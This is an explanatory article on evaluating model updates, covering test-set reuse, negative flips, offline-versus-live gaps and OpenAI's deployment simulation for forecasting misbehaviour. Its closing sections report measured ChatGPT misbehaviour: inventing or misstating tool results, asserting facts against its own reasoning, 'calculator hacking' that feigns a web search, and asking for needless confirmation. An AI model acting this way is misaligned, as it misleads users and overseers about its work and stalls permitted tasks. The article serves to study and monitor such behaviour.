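Testing 32 models requires only 32 guarantees if developers never see the results. But if they see a pass or fail after each test, their next model can depend on all the earlier results, and there are 2³² possible sequences of results. The table shows the formula applied to measuring a model's accuracy.

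| Use of the test set | Labels for a 1-point tolerance at 99.99% reliability | Tolerance with 2,000 labels at 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 46,052 | 2.7 points |
| 32 models, results hidden from developers | 63,381 | 4.0 points |
| 32 models, pass or fail reported each time | 156,956 | 7.9 points |

A third option is to report each failure but retire the test set the first time a model passes. This needs no more labels than hiding the results, because until a model passes, the only possible sequence of results is all failures.

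These figures allow for the worst case. If the new and old models differ on at most 10% of predictions, the number of labels needed falls to about 29,000 with results hidden and 67,000 with feedback. If the team labels only the examples on which the models disagree, it needs about 2,200 labels for each new model. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds each. Labelling the shop's customer complaints would take longer, because staff would need more than two seconds to read each one.

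*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that also reports only pass or fail, but uses the allowed error more efficiently. Five successive updates have 31 possible tests across all sequences of passes and failures, so splitting a 5% error rate equally leaves about 0.16% for each test. When an update is approved, the method passes its share on to later tests. It also accounts for how similar the updates are. In the experiments, it approved substantially more good updates than the equal split and still controlled the error rate. The team includes researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. New medical test data are expensive to collect, which makes reuse tempting.

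### Why ImageNet survived years of reuse

If these warnings are right, a heavily used public test set should become misleading. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade. The team followed the original procedures to build new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then rescored many published models on them.

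On the new tests, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. The newest models lost the least. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the most past results to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet.

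Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowered every model's score on new data by the same amount, but that would not have changed which model was best.

One possible reason for the lack of overfitting is that researchers, rather like the Ladder, pay attention only to clear improvements. Another is that the models resemble each other, so testing 20 of them gives fewer chances for a lucky score than testing 20 unrelated models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

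A larger test set also helps. Mania and colleagues calculate that, if nobody uses earlier scores to design later models, the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test are enough to measure more than 250,000 models with 95% confidence that every score is within 1 point of the model's true accuracy. The shop's 2,000 messages are too few to measure even one model that precisely, because the 95% range is about 1.3 points either side of its score.

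The ImageNet and BRIDGE results are therefore compatible. The ImageNet models ranged from 35% to 83% accuracy among the published examples, and reuse changed their ranking little because the gaps were so large. A launch decision often depends on a difference of half a point, and Sunaryono found that many apparent gains of that size were false. The shop can trust an old test set to spot a much better router long after the set has stopped being reliable for close decisions.

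### Bio-creep: many small losses

Small losses accepted at each release would add up even if every release had a fresh test set. Ten releases that each lose 0.4 points, for example, together lose 4. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study this effect in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call it bio-creep, a term from drug trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved.

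In one simulation, each update to a medical classifier could lose up to 5 points on either of two measures, the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures alternating. Every update was acceptable by itself, but each pair left both measures 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved model let both measures fall well below where they started.

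Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference model stops this, but the reference becomes too easy to match as models improve. If the shop's router has improved from 90% to 93%, a candidate at 89.6% is still within 0.5 points of the original. In another of the simulations, models improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. Comparing candidates only with the first model gave the worst results in that simulation, about as bad as approving everything.

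The policies that controlled bio-creep required each candidate to be acceptable against every model approved so far. Testing went from the oldest model to the newest and stopped at the first failure, so adding comparisons did not require a stricter standard for each one. One policy also made a model the new benchmark whenever it proved better than the previous benchmark. The shop could use a simpler rule and compare each candidate with both the incumbent and the best model it has confirmed so far. The bio-creep policies used newly collected data and assumed that the patients stayed much the same, so a change in customers' messages would weaken the protection.

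### Test questions in training data

Language models learn from text that may include published test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and it can inflate a score even if the team has never used the test before. If a model can work out the answers to 80% of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random 10%, it scores 82% (0.9 × 80% + 10%). The 2 extra points are four times the shop's margin but would not help customers.

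The most direct protection is to keep the questions private, as Humanity's First Exam does with most of its prompts. The shop's own messages are private too, but they stop being a clean test if staff paste them into a prompt as examples, or if a supplier trains on the requests it receives. The shop should check whether its contract allows such training before it sends the whole held-out set to a hosted model. Once developers receive a retired test set for tuning, it can't serve as a gate again.

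A team can look for contamination by writing new questions and checking whether scores fall. A fall alone is weak evidence, because scores can also fall when the new test is harder. This is probably why every model scored lower in the ImageNet replication. Comparing two models on both the old and new test sets is more informative.

| | Old messages | Messages from after both models' training | Change |
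|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90.0% | 87.0% | −3.0 |
| Candidate | 92.0% | 87.2% | −4.8 |
| Candidate's lead | 2.0 | 0.2 | −1.8 |

In this invented example, harder messages could explain the 3 points that both models lost. The candidate's extra loss of 1.8 points is consistent with memorisation, but the candidate might also be worse at handling new products. With 2,000 messages in each set and the usual standard error of 0.53 points for each lead, the extra loss is about 2.4 times its standard error, enough to justify a closer look at the candidate's training data. Either way, the shop should base its decision on the newer messages.

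### Refreshing a suite

A new test set rarely matches the old one in difficulty. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, and varied only how many people had to agree that a photograph belonged to its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. Small choices in selecting examples can change a score much more than most model updates do.

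The shop therefore has to rescore the incumbent whenever it changes the test set, and compare the candidate with that new score.

Replacing only part of the test set at a time makes scores easier to compare between versions of the set. The shop could replace the oldest 500 of its 2,000 messages every three months, so that each message is used for a year and 1,500 stay the same from one version to the next. Scores on those 1,500 show whether a change in the overall score comes from the model or from the new messages. But the retained messages have been used more, so close decisions should rely on the new ones, and 500 may be too few to settle them.

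Adding up the gains from successive releases is a poor way to track progress over several years because their errors accumulate. If four gains each have an independent standard error of 0.53 points, the standard error of their total is 1.06 points. Comparing the candidate directly with the reference model on the current test set is more accurate. To do this, the shop has to keep the reference model working, which it can do with its own router but not with a hosted model that the supplier has withdrawn.

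## Why can a model with a better average still break things?

Suppose a fresh test set confirms that the shop's candidate is 0.8 points more accurate than the incumbent, but the candidate misroutes 48 messages that the incumbent sent to the right team. These new errors are called negative flips.

### Counting negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide the flips by the number of test examples:

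negative flip rate = examples only the incumbent gets right ÷ all examples

For the shop, this is 48 ÷ 2,000, or 2.4%. Accuracy still rose because the candidate got 64 messages right (3.2%) that the incumbent had got wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the examples the incumbent got right, which gives 48 ÷ 1,800, or 2.7%. The choice of denominator matters more when the incumbent is weak. If it had got only 1,000 messages right, the same 48 flips would be 2.4% of all messages but 4.8% of those it got right.

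The shop can judge whether 2.4% is high by comparing it with the flip rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. The incumbent is right on 90% of messages and the candidate is wrong on 9.2%, so that rate would be about 8.3%. The shop's rate is 29% of that. Yan and colleagues got a ratio of 30% when they trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, so by this measure the shop's candidate flips about as much as an ordinary retraining would.

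Retraining causes flips because training is partly random. For example, a model starts from random numbers. Yan and colleagues also trained two copies of a larger classifier. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and fix errors on as many, leaving the average unchanged.

### How flips hurt users and software

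*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned she can trust it on elderly patients. An update raises accuracy to 98% but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she accepts predictions she should now check.

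The researchers tested this effect in a game with paid online workers. Each worker judged 150 boxes with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first. Workers earned 4 cents when they accepted a correct answer from Marvin and lost 16 cents when they accepted a wrong one. They could instead get the correct answer another way, but earned nothing for that box. Always accepting Marvin's answer would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

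After 75 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. When the update only removed errors, the workers' results improved. When it added errors on boxes where workers had learned to trust Marvin, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved. Their results stabilised once they had learned where the new errors were, so part of the harm was temporary. Real models rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares" when they fail, and their users may have less exact habits to unlearn.

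Software that uses a model's outputs doesn't adapt to a new model unless somebody changes it. Suppose another program at the shop opens a return automatically whenever the router's score for returns exceeds 0.9. A candidate could route every message to the same team as the current model but give higher scores, and the program would then open more returns. Sift, which sells fraud scores to other companies, reports in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* that most of its customers' uses are sensitive to shifts in the scores. The shop should also count how many messages cross each threshold under the two models.

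### Training models to flip less

Early work treated every changed prediction as undesirable. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues studied churn, the share of examples on which two models give different predictions. If one model is 90% accurate and its successor 91%, churn can be from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every change is a correction, and labelling 10 disagreements is enough to confirm the improvement, while at 19% it takes almost 1,000. The shop's models disagree on 142 messages, so churn is 7.1%, although the same gain was possible with 0.8%.

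To reduce churn, the researchers trained the new model on a blend of the true labels and the old model's predictions wherever the old model was right. In nine tests on three datasets, churn fell every time, usually by about 20%, and the new model's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. The chance that 100 labelled disagreements would confirm an improvement rose in six tests, in one case from 42% to 87%. It fell in the other three because the method removed some corrections along with the needless changes.

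Bansal and colleagues penalised only harmful changes, by giving more weight in training to errors on examples the old model got right. In six comparisons using ordinary training, a new model trained on 5,000 examples kept only 40% to 76% of the correct predictions of an old model trained on 200, whereas the shop's candidate keeps 97.3%. The researchers' figures may be low partly because their old models had learned from very little data. Adding the penalty recovered some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a much larger loss.

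Yan and colleagues tried a related method called focal distillation. Distillation trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs, and the focal version gave six times as much weight to examples the old model got right. The table shows its effect on ImageNet, the image collection from the earlier replication study.

| Update | Flip rate, ordinary training | Flip rate, focal distillation | Extra errors per 1,000 images |
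|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, trained again | 6.4% | 2.4% | 2 |
| Larger model of a similar design | 4.9% | 2.9% | 7 |
| Larger model of a different design | 4.0% | 2.6% | 10 |
| Larger model and twice the data | 3.6% | 2.4% | 41 |

When the researchers retrained the same model, focal distillation avoided about 41 flips per 1,000 images and caused 2 extra errors. In the last row, it avoided 11 flips and caused 41 extra errors. Imitating the old model adds the most errors when the new one could have been much better. Averaging 16 models for each version, old and new, reduced flips to 1.7% and also lowered the error rate, but it takes 16 times as much computing.

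*MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff and colleagues, extended the idea to language models that a team has fine-tuned for its own task. When the base model changes, the team trains a "compatibility adapter", a small add-on meant to keep both the new model's gains and what the old one got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) returned to images and focused on the margin between the correct class's score and those of the other classes. If the margin is small, a slight change in the model can turn a correct answer into an error.

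### Predicting which answers will flip

Some recent work tries to find the unstable examples instead. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trained a second model on a random resample of the same data and noted where the two models disagreed. On all eight chemistry datasets, these disagreements were a better guide than the model's own uncertainty to which predictions would change after retraining. The method requires one extra training run.

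If the shop could predict flips, it could keep the old model running and send it the risky messages. The predictions would have to be accurate, because the old model is worse on average. Sending it a random 10% of messages would restore some right answers but lose a larger number of the candidate's corrections.

Sheng and Lu tested this idea on five updates of open language models, using benchmarks in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new model's confidence predicted flips well on one multiple-choice test, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly, and a team doesn't know which questions those are in live use. Across all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than guessing. On harder mathematics and on programming, measures of how much the two models' probabilities differed helped more often,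 but no measure was best for every task and update.

Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model rarely gave a clear gain. It added 1.8 points on one programming test, but that test had only 164 problems, and the researchers chose the measure after seeing the results. Running two models to catch flips is hard to justify on this evidence.

### When to accept flips

The shop can estimate whether the update is worthwhile. The candidate fixes 64 messages and breaks 48, so the update does net harm if a new error causes more than 64 ÷ 48, or about 1.33, times the harm that a correction prevents. New errors can easily be that harmful. If staff have stopped checking delivery messages because the incumbent handled them well, a misrouted delivery complaint may wait for days.

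Staff should read all 48 flips before the launch. Some may be ambiguous messages that either of two teams could handle, and some may have the wrong label. A cluster of flips among fraud complaints would be more serious, and a slice gate may block the launch if that slice has enough examples. With a language model, some flips may also be ordinary variation between runs. If 1.5% of the incumbent's answers flip between two runs, that variation may explain most of a 2.4% flip rate.

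A rule against all flips, meaning cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, would block almost every update, including a retraining of the same model. A better rule forbids flips on a short list of important cases and accepts scattered flips that do little harm elsewhere. If the new model is worse at something staff rely on but still worth launching, the shop should tell them what to start checking.

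### Moving to a supplier's new model

Teams that build on a supplier's language model usually can't retrain it to avoid flips. They can often choose a fixed version, which protects them from unannounced changes until the supplier withdraws it.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version of their paper, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

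Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability. Every number in the prime-number test was prime, so the score measured how often a model answered "prime" rather than whether it could identify primes. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which the coding test counted as a failure without checking whether the code itself was right. Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

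Later studies have found both kinds of change. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that new Claude versions switched programming languages and added unwanted explanations. Sheng and Lu graded only the final answer, or ran the code, and still found flips in every update they studied. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

An answer the software can't read needs a different fix from a wrong answer. Suppose the shop's router is a hosted language model that gets 1,800 of 2,000 messages right. Its replacement, given the same prompt, gets 1,680 right and has 180 negative flips. Staff find that in 150 of these, the new model names the right team but adds a sentence of explanation, which the shop's software can't read. If a new line in the prompt fixes those 150 and changes nothing else, the replacement gets 1,830 right, and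 the 30 remaining flips are real routing errors.

The shop should start this work as soon as the replacement is available. It should save the old version's answers and scores while it still can, run the full suite on the new version with the old prompt, and then adjust the prompt using development messages, not the held-out set. For customers, the comparison that matters is between the old model with its old prompt and the new model with its revised prompt.

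If the replacement fails, the shop can't keep the current model for long. It can test another supplier's model, run an open model itself, or have staff handle the kinds of messages the replacement gets wrong.

### Updating one part of a larger system

A language model that writes replies often depends on a retriever to find relevant passages, such as the returns policy, for it to read. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a retriever that matches words with each of three neural ones and tested them on three sets of questions. Every replacement found a relevant passage for more questions overall, but failed on some questions where the old retriever had succeeded. On one set of 3,452 questions, with ten passages retrieved for each, the best replacement raised the number of successes from 1,600 to 2,959 but failed on 63 of the questions where the old one had succeeded. With only one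 passage retrieved per question, the replacements failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the old retriever's successes.

Mixing the old and new results reduced these losses, but sometimes it also reduced the net gain. For one retriever, a combined ranking cut the lost questions from 97 to 23, but the net gain fell from 1,177 questions to 873. On another set, alternating passages from the two retrievers cut the lost questions from 143 to 40 and raised the net gain from 604 to 669.

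When Irankhah and Arif gave the passages from one question set to a small language model, only 15% to 21% of the lost passages turned a right answer into a wrong one, mainly because the model had already been getting most of those questions wrong. Of the 79 questions it had been answering correctly, it got 76 wrong after the passage was lost. A stronger model might have had more right answers to lose, so the shop needs to test its own complete system.

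Testing the complete system after every small update can be slow. Ordinary software teams save time by rerunning only tests that depend on changed files, but this doesn't work for a retrained module. Its source code may be unchanged, so the method selects no tests. If the method also tracks the file that holds the model's learned numbers, it selects every test.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, propose a cheaper way to choose. They simulated a two-armed robot that fits a peg into a hole in four phases: reach, grasp, lift and place. A separate module controls each phase. With four versions of each module, there were 48 possible single-module updates. Their method works in three steps:

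1. Let each module control the whole task by itself for 100 attempts and record its success rate.
2. If the old and new modules differ by at least 10 points, accept the better one without a full test.
3. If they are closer, test the complete chain of modules and accept a drop of up to 5 points.

An update's reference label was "harmful" unless the update raised the complete system's success rate. The table shows how often each method's result matched the reference label.

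| Method | Agreement with the label | Harmful updates accepted | Full tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo test only | 75.0% | 11 of 24 | 0 |
| Solo test, then a full test for close cases | 81.25% | 9 of 24 | 24 |
| Full test every time | 75.0% | 12 of 24 | 48 |

The combined method did not measure quality better than full testing. The label allowed no drop, while the full test allowed 5 points, and this difference caused all 12 of full testing's disagreements with the label. When the researchers used only 30 attempts per test, full testing agreed with the label 85.4% of the time and the combined method 75.0%. Better evidence for the method is that running full tests on a random half of the updates gave only 75.1% agreement on average. The saving is also smaller than it appears in the table because the count of full tests leaves out the solo tests, though a team runs those once per module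 and can reuse the results.

Solo tests worked for the peg task partly because one reaching module was far better than the rest, succeeding 88% of the time alone, while every other module succeeded 32% of the time or less. A module's position in the chain also matters. In a door-opening task, a strong grasping module raised one chain's success from 0% to 83%, but a strong placing module left the same chain at 0% because the robot had already failed before that module took over.

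The shop could use a similar rule to reject a retriever that does much worse when tested alone. Accepting one because it does better alone is riskier, since every retriever in *RAGFlip* improved overall but still failed on some questions that had worked before. The shop should at least rerun its regression tests on the final replies.

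## How well do offline results predict behaviour in production?

Tests on stored data can only predict how a model will behave after launch. Companies that have compared these predictions with live results have found anything from almost no relation to near-perfect agreement.

### Offline gains and business results

*150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) examines 23 pairs of models at the travel company Booking.com. Each pair consisted of a new model and one that had already proved its value in a randomised experiment. The paper compares the new model's offline gain with its effect on a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book. The correlation was −0.1, according to *Surprise*, a Data Science Central article about the paper. A correlation of 1 would mean that business results rose exactly in line with offline scores, and 0 would mean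 no linear relation.

With 23 pairs, the standard formula gives a 90% confidence interval for the correlation of about −0.44 to +0.26. This rules out a strong positive relation but not a weak one. Most of the new models had improved offline, so their scores covered a narrow range, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. A product that has improved for years may have little business value left to gain. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle customers. If the old and new models mostly agree, few customers see any change. Motohashi's (2019) slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that is 80% accurate. If its successor corrects half of the errors and makes new ones on 5% of all cases, the two models differ on only about 15% of cases.

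A model's speed also affects its results in production. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its responses by about 30%, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%. A more accurate but slower model could therefore lose more bookings than it gains.

Amazon's product search gave a very different result. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) checked 114 pairs of ranking models to see whether the model with the better offline score also sold more items in live tests. The offline data came from about two million real queries, which the team replayed soon after customers typed them.

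The best offline measures used NDCG, a score that gives more credit for relevant products near the top of the list. A relevant product in position *i* adds 1 ÷ log₂(1 + *i*) to a total, so it adds 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. NDCG is this total divided by the highest total possible for that query. The table shows how often three of the 36 measures predicted the live winner.

| What counts as relevant | Positions scored | All 114 pairs | The 101 pairs with a clear live winner |
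|---|---|---|---|
| The customer bought the product | Top 10, with more credit near the top | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| The product's estimated chance of purchase | Top 10, with more credit near the top | 72.8% | 77.2% |
| The product's estimated chance of purchase | Top 20, all equal | 62.3% | 66.3% |

The Amazon and Booking.com results are compatible. Amazon asked only which of two models was better, and most of its pairs had a clear winner. It is harder to predict whether a larger offline gain will bring a larger business gain, which is what Booking.com tested. Amazon's best measures also counted purchases, which is almost the same as the business measure.

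The shop can't judge from either result how far to trust its own tests. To find out, it can record the offline and live results of every candidate it tries, including those that fail, and count how often the two agree.

### When live data differ from test data

Sometimes the offline result is correct for the test data, but the model receives different data after launch. The delivery company DoorDash found this with a model that ranks restaurant advertisements. The model did well offline but performed worse than the production model in a shadow deployment (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024, *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models*). The table gives each AUC relative to the production model's live AUC in September.

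| Model | Requests | Feature values | Relative AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | June | Logged live | +0.77% |
| New | June | Rebuilt offline | +2.1% |
| New | September | Served live | −1.8% |
| New | September | Rebuilt offline | +2.05% |

The last row shows that the live feature values caused the poor results. On the September requests, the new model did well with the rebuilt values and badly with the live ones. If the cause had been a change in customers between June and September, the model should have done badly with both.

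The offline data was built on the assumption that each feature would be one day old. In production, most values were two or three days old because the software took longer than that to calculate and upload them. The live store also kept old values after newer runs had stopped producing them. These made up 45.6% of the values fetched for one feature, which described a customer's history with a particular restaurant.

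DoorDash retrained the model on older feature values, to match what it would receive in production, and the gap between offline and live AUC fell from 4.3% to 0.76%. Some of that drop probably came from a lower, more realistic offline score. Song and colleagues' longer-term solution is to log the exact feature values the live system uses and train on those. This removes both problems, but whenever a team adds a feature, it has to wait for the logs to build up.

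Pinterest had a similar problem with a model that filters ads before later models rank them. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy*, the new model cut one measure of prediction error by 20% to 45% offline, but advertisers' cost per customer action in a key segment stayed the same or got slightly worse. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, ruled out mistakes in the offline test and slow responses as causes. They also raised the new model's share of traffic from about 20% to 70%, in case the rest of the system had adapted to the old model, but this didn't help.

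The team then found that the model had learned to rely on several important features that were in the training logs but had never reached the live system. The live system also compared numerical summaries of users with those of advertisements, and the two sometimes came from different versions of the model. Fixing these faults removed most of the difference between the tested system and the live one.

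### Proxy measures

Even when offline and production data are identical, an offline score usually measures something easier to observe than the result the company wants. A Booking.com model learned to earn more clicks, a proxy for bookings, by recommending hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers presumably clicked to compare the hotels, but so many near-identical choices overwhelmed some of them and reduced bookings.

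A proxy measure can detect differences between models and still rank the wrong one higher. At Amazon, measures based on estimated chance of purchase found statistically significant differences between models at least as often as those based on actual purchases, but they agreed with live test results on which model was better much less often.

The shop's routing accuracy is also a proxy for what customers care about, which is how soon somebody solves their problem. A candidate model could send more messages to the right team but lengthen the busiest team's queue by sending it most of the ambiguous ones. The shop could test for this by simulating the queues with past staffing and message times.

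A better model may also have little effect because other parts of the system decide the outcome. Cheng and colleagues found that once Pinterest's filter reached a certain quality, the later ranking stages and the auction limited results instead. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) reports a similar pattern in another advertising system. Offline scores generally tracked revenue less closely at the first stage, where several methods supply advertisements in parallel, than at the next stage.

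These problems make published offline gains hard to interpret. Jannach and Jugovac reviewed the evidence in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) and concluded that questions remained about both the business effects of these systems and how academic researchers compare algorithms.

### Replaying logged choices

A team replays logged data by feeding past requests to the candidate model and scoring its outputs. This is straightforward for the shop's router, because where a message should go doesn't depend on where the current model sent it. Recommendations are harder to score, because if the current model showed a customer a chair, the team can't tell from the log whether she would have bought a rug had she been shown one.

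The shop can still estimate the answer if the incumbent sometimes chooses at random and the log records the chance of each choice, called its propensity. The inverse-propensity estimate gives more weight to choices that the candidate would make more often than the incumbent did:

estimated value = sum of (candidate's chance of the logged choice ÷ incumbent's chance of it × result) ÷ number of visits

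Suppose the shop's website recommends one of three products on each of 1,000 visits, and the result is 1 if the customer buys it and 0 otherwise.

| Product | Incumbent's chance | Candidate's chance | Weight | Visits | Purchases | Weighted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 800 | 40 | 10 |
| Lamp | 10% | 30% | 3 | 100 | 8 | 24 |
| Rug | 10% | 50% | 5 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
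| Total | | | | 1,000 | 58 | 84 |

With the incumbent model, 5.8% of visits led to a purchase, and the estimate for the candidate is 8.4%. The candidate would show the rug five times as often as the incumbent, so the estimate counts each rug purchase as five purchases.

This also makes the estimate noisy, because ten rug purchases account for 50 of the 84 weighted purchases. The estimated gain of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 1.5, so it is too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. If the incumbent had shown the rug on only one visit in 1,000, a single rug purchase would have counted as 500.

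The method cannot evaluate a product that the incumbent never shows, because the log contains no results for that product to reweight. It also gives wrong estimates if the recorded chances are wrong, or if customers' tastes have changed since the shop collected the data. It treats each visit separately, so it misses effects that build up over several visits, such as customers getting tired of seeing rugs.

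Teams often cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this can make the estimate too low. With a cap of 3, the ten rug purchases would count as 30 instead of 50, and the estimate would fall from 8.4% to 6.4%. *Offline A/B testing* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) found that existing ways of making this trade-off worked poorly for personalised recommendations. It proposed an estimator that models the error from capping, and compared the different estimators' estimates with the results of live A/B tests on a large commercial system.

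These estimates are most useful for deciding which candidates to test live. A Recsperts podcast episode that discussed Booking.com's recommendations gives this advice and stresses that the method only works if the live system makes some choices at random. Those random choices would lose the shop a few sales, because some customers would see a product they are predicted to be less likely to buy.

### Deployment Simulation

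Inverse-propensity estimates don't suit written replies, because a new language model would almost never produce exactly the reply in the log. A team can instead ask the candidate to write its own reply to each logged message and grade the result. OpenAI uses this approach to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

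1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions for each, and use the share of replies that misbehave as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to live conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

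The last step is unusual for a safety test because it can show that the forecast was wrong. Most evaluation suites produce a score on difficult prompts but no estimate of how often users will see a failure.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and false claims about using tools. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. The forecasts may therefore be less accurate for the excluded conversations.

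The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It made its forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was mainly compared with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three updates, the live rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the usual test 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the test could not predict a change in either direction.

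The 92% figure applies only to large changes, and a team doesn't know before launch which changes will be large. Across all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the result correctly in 20, and the difficult prompts did so in 16.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The same graders measured the forecasts and the results, so this error doesn't include any mistakes they made both times.

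Across 20 behaviours, the simulation was no more accurate on average than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

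| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, was 21 times too low. A team that relied on it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled. The forecast for invented tool results, though, would have been a useful warning.

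The evidence is also weaker for the forecasts that existed before release. On the nine behaviours where the difficult prompts also gave a rate, the 6 March forecasts were not significantly more accurate than those rates (p = 0.13). The improved April forecasts were significantly more accurate (p = 0.006), but correcting an error in the comparison after the results were known raised the p-value to 0.047.

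To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own live conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same, so differences larger than chance had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system, and they have since fixed that software. DoorDash had found the same kind of problem in its feature values.

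The shop can replay last week's messages through its current model, before it has a new one to test, and compare the replies with the ones customers received. If the failure rate is much lower in the replay than it was in production, the shop should fix the replay before using it to judge a new model.

Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors but still matter. For many behaviours, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than a longer history. Even recent conversations can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

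The search for new misbehaviour has been tested on only one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in those releases.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, which makes its work harder to replay. Letting an unreleased agent use the real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. So when OpenAI replayed about 120,000 coding sessions from its staff, it had another language model imitate the tools.

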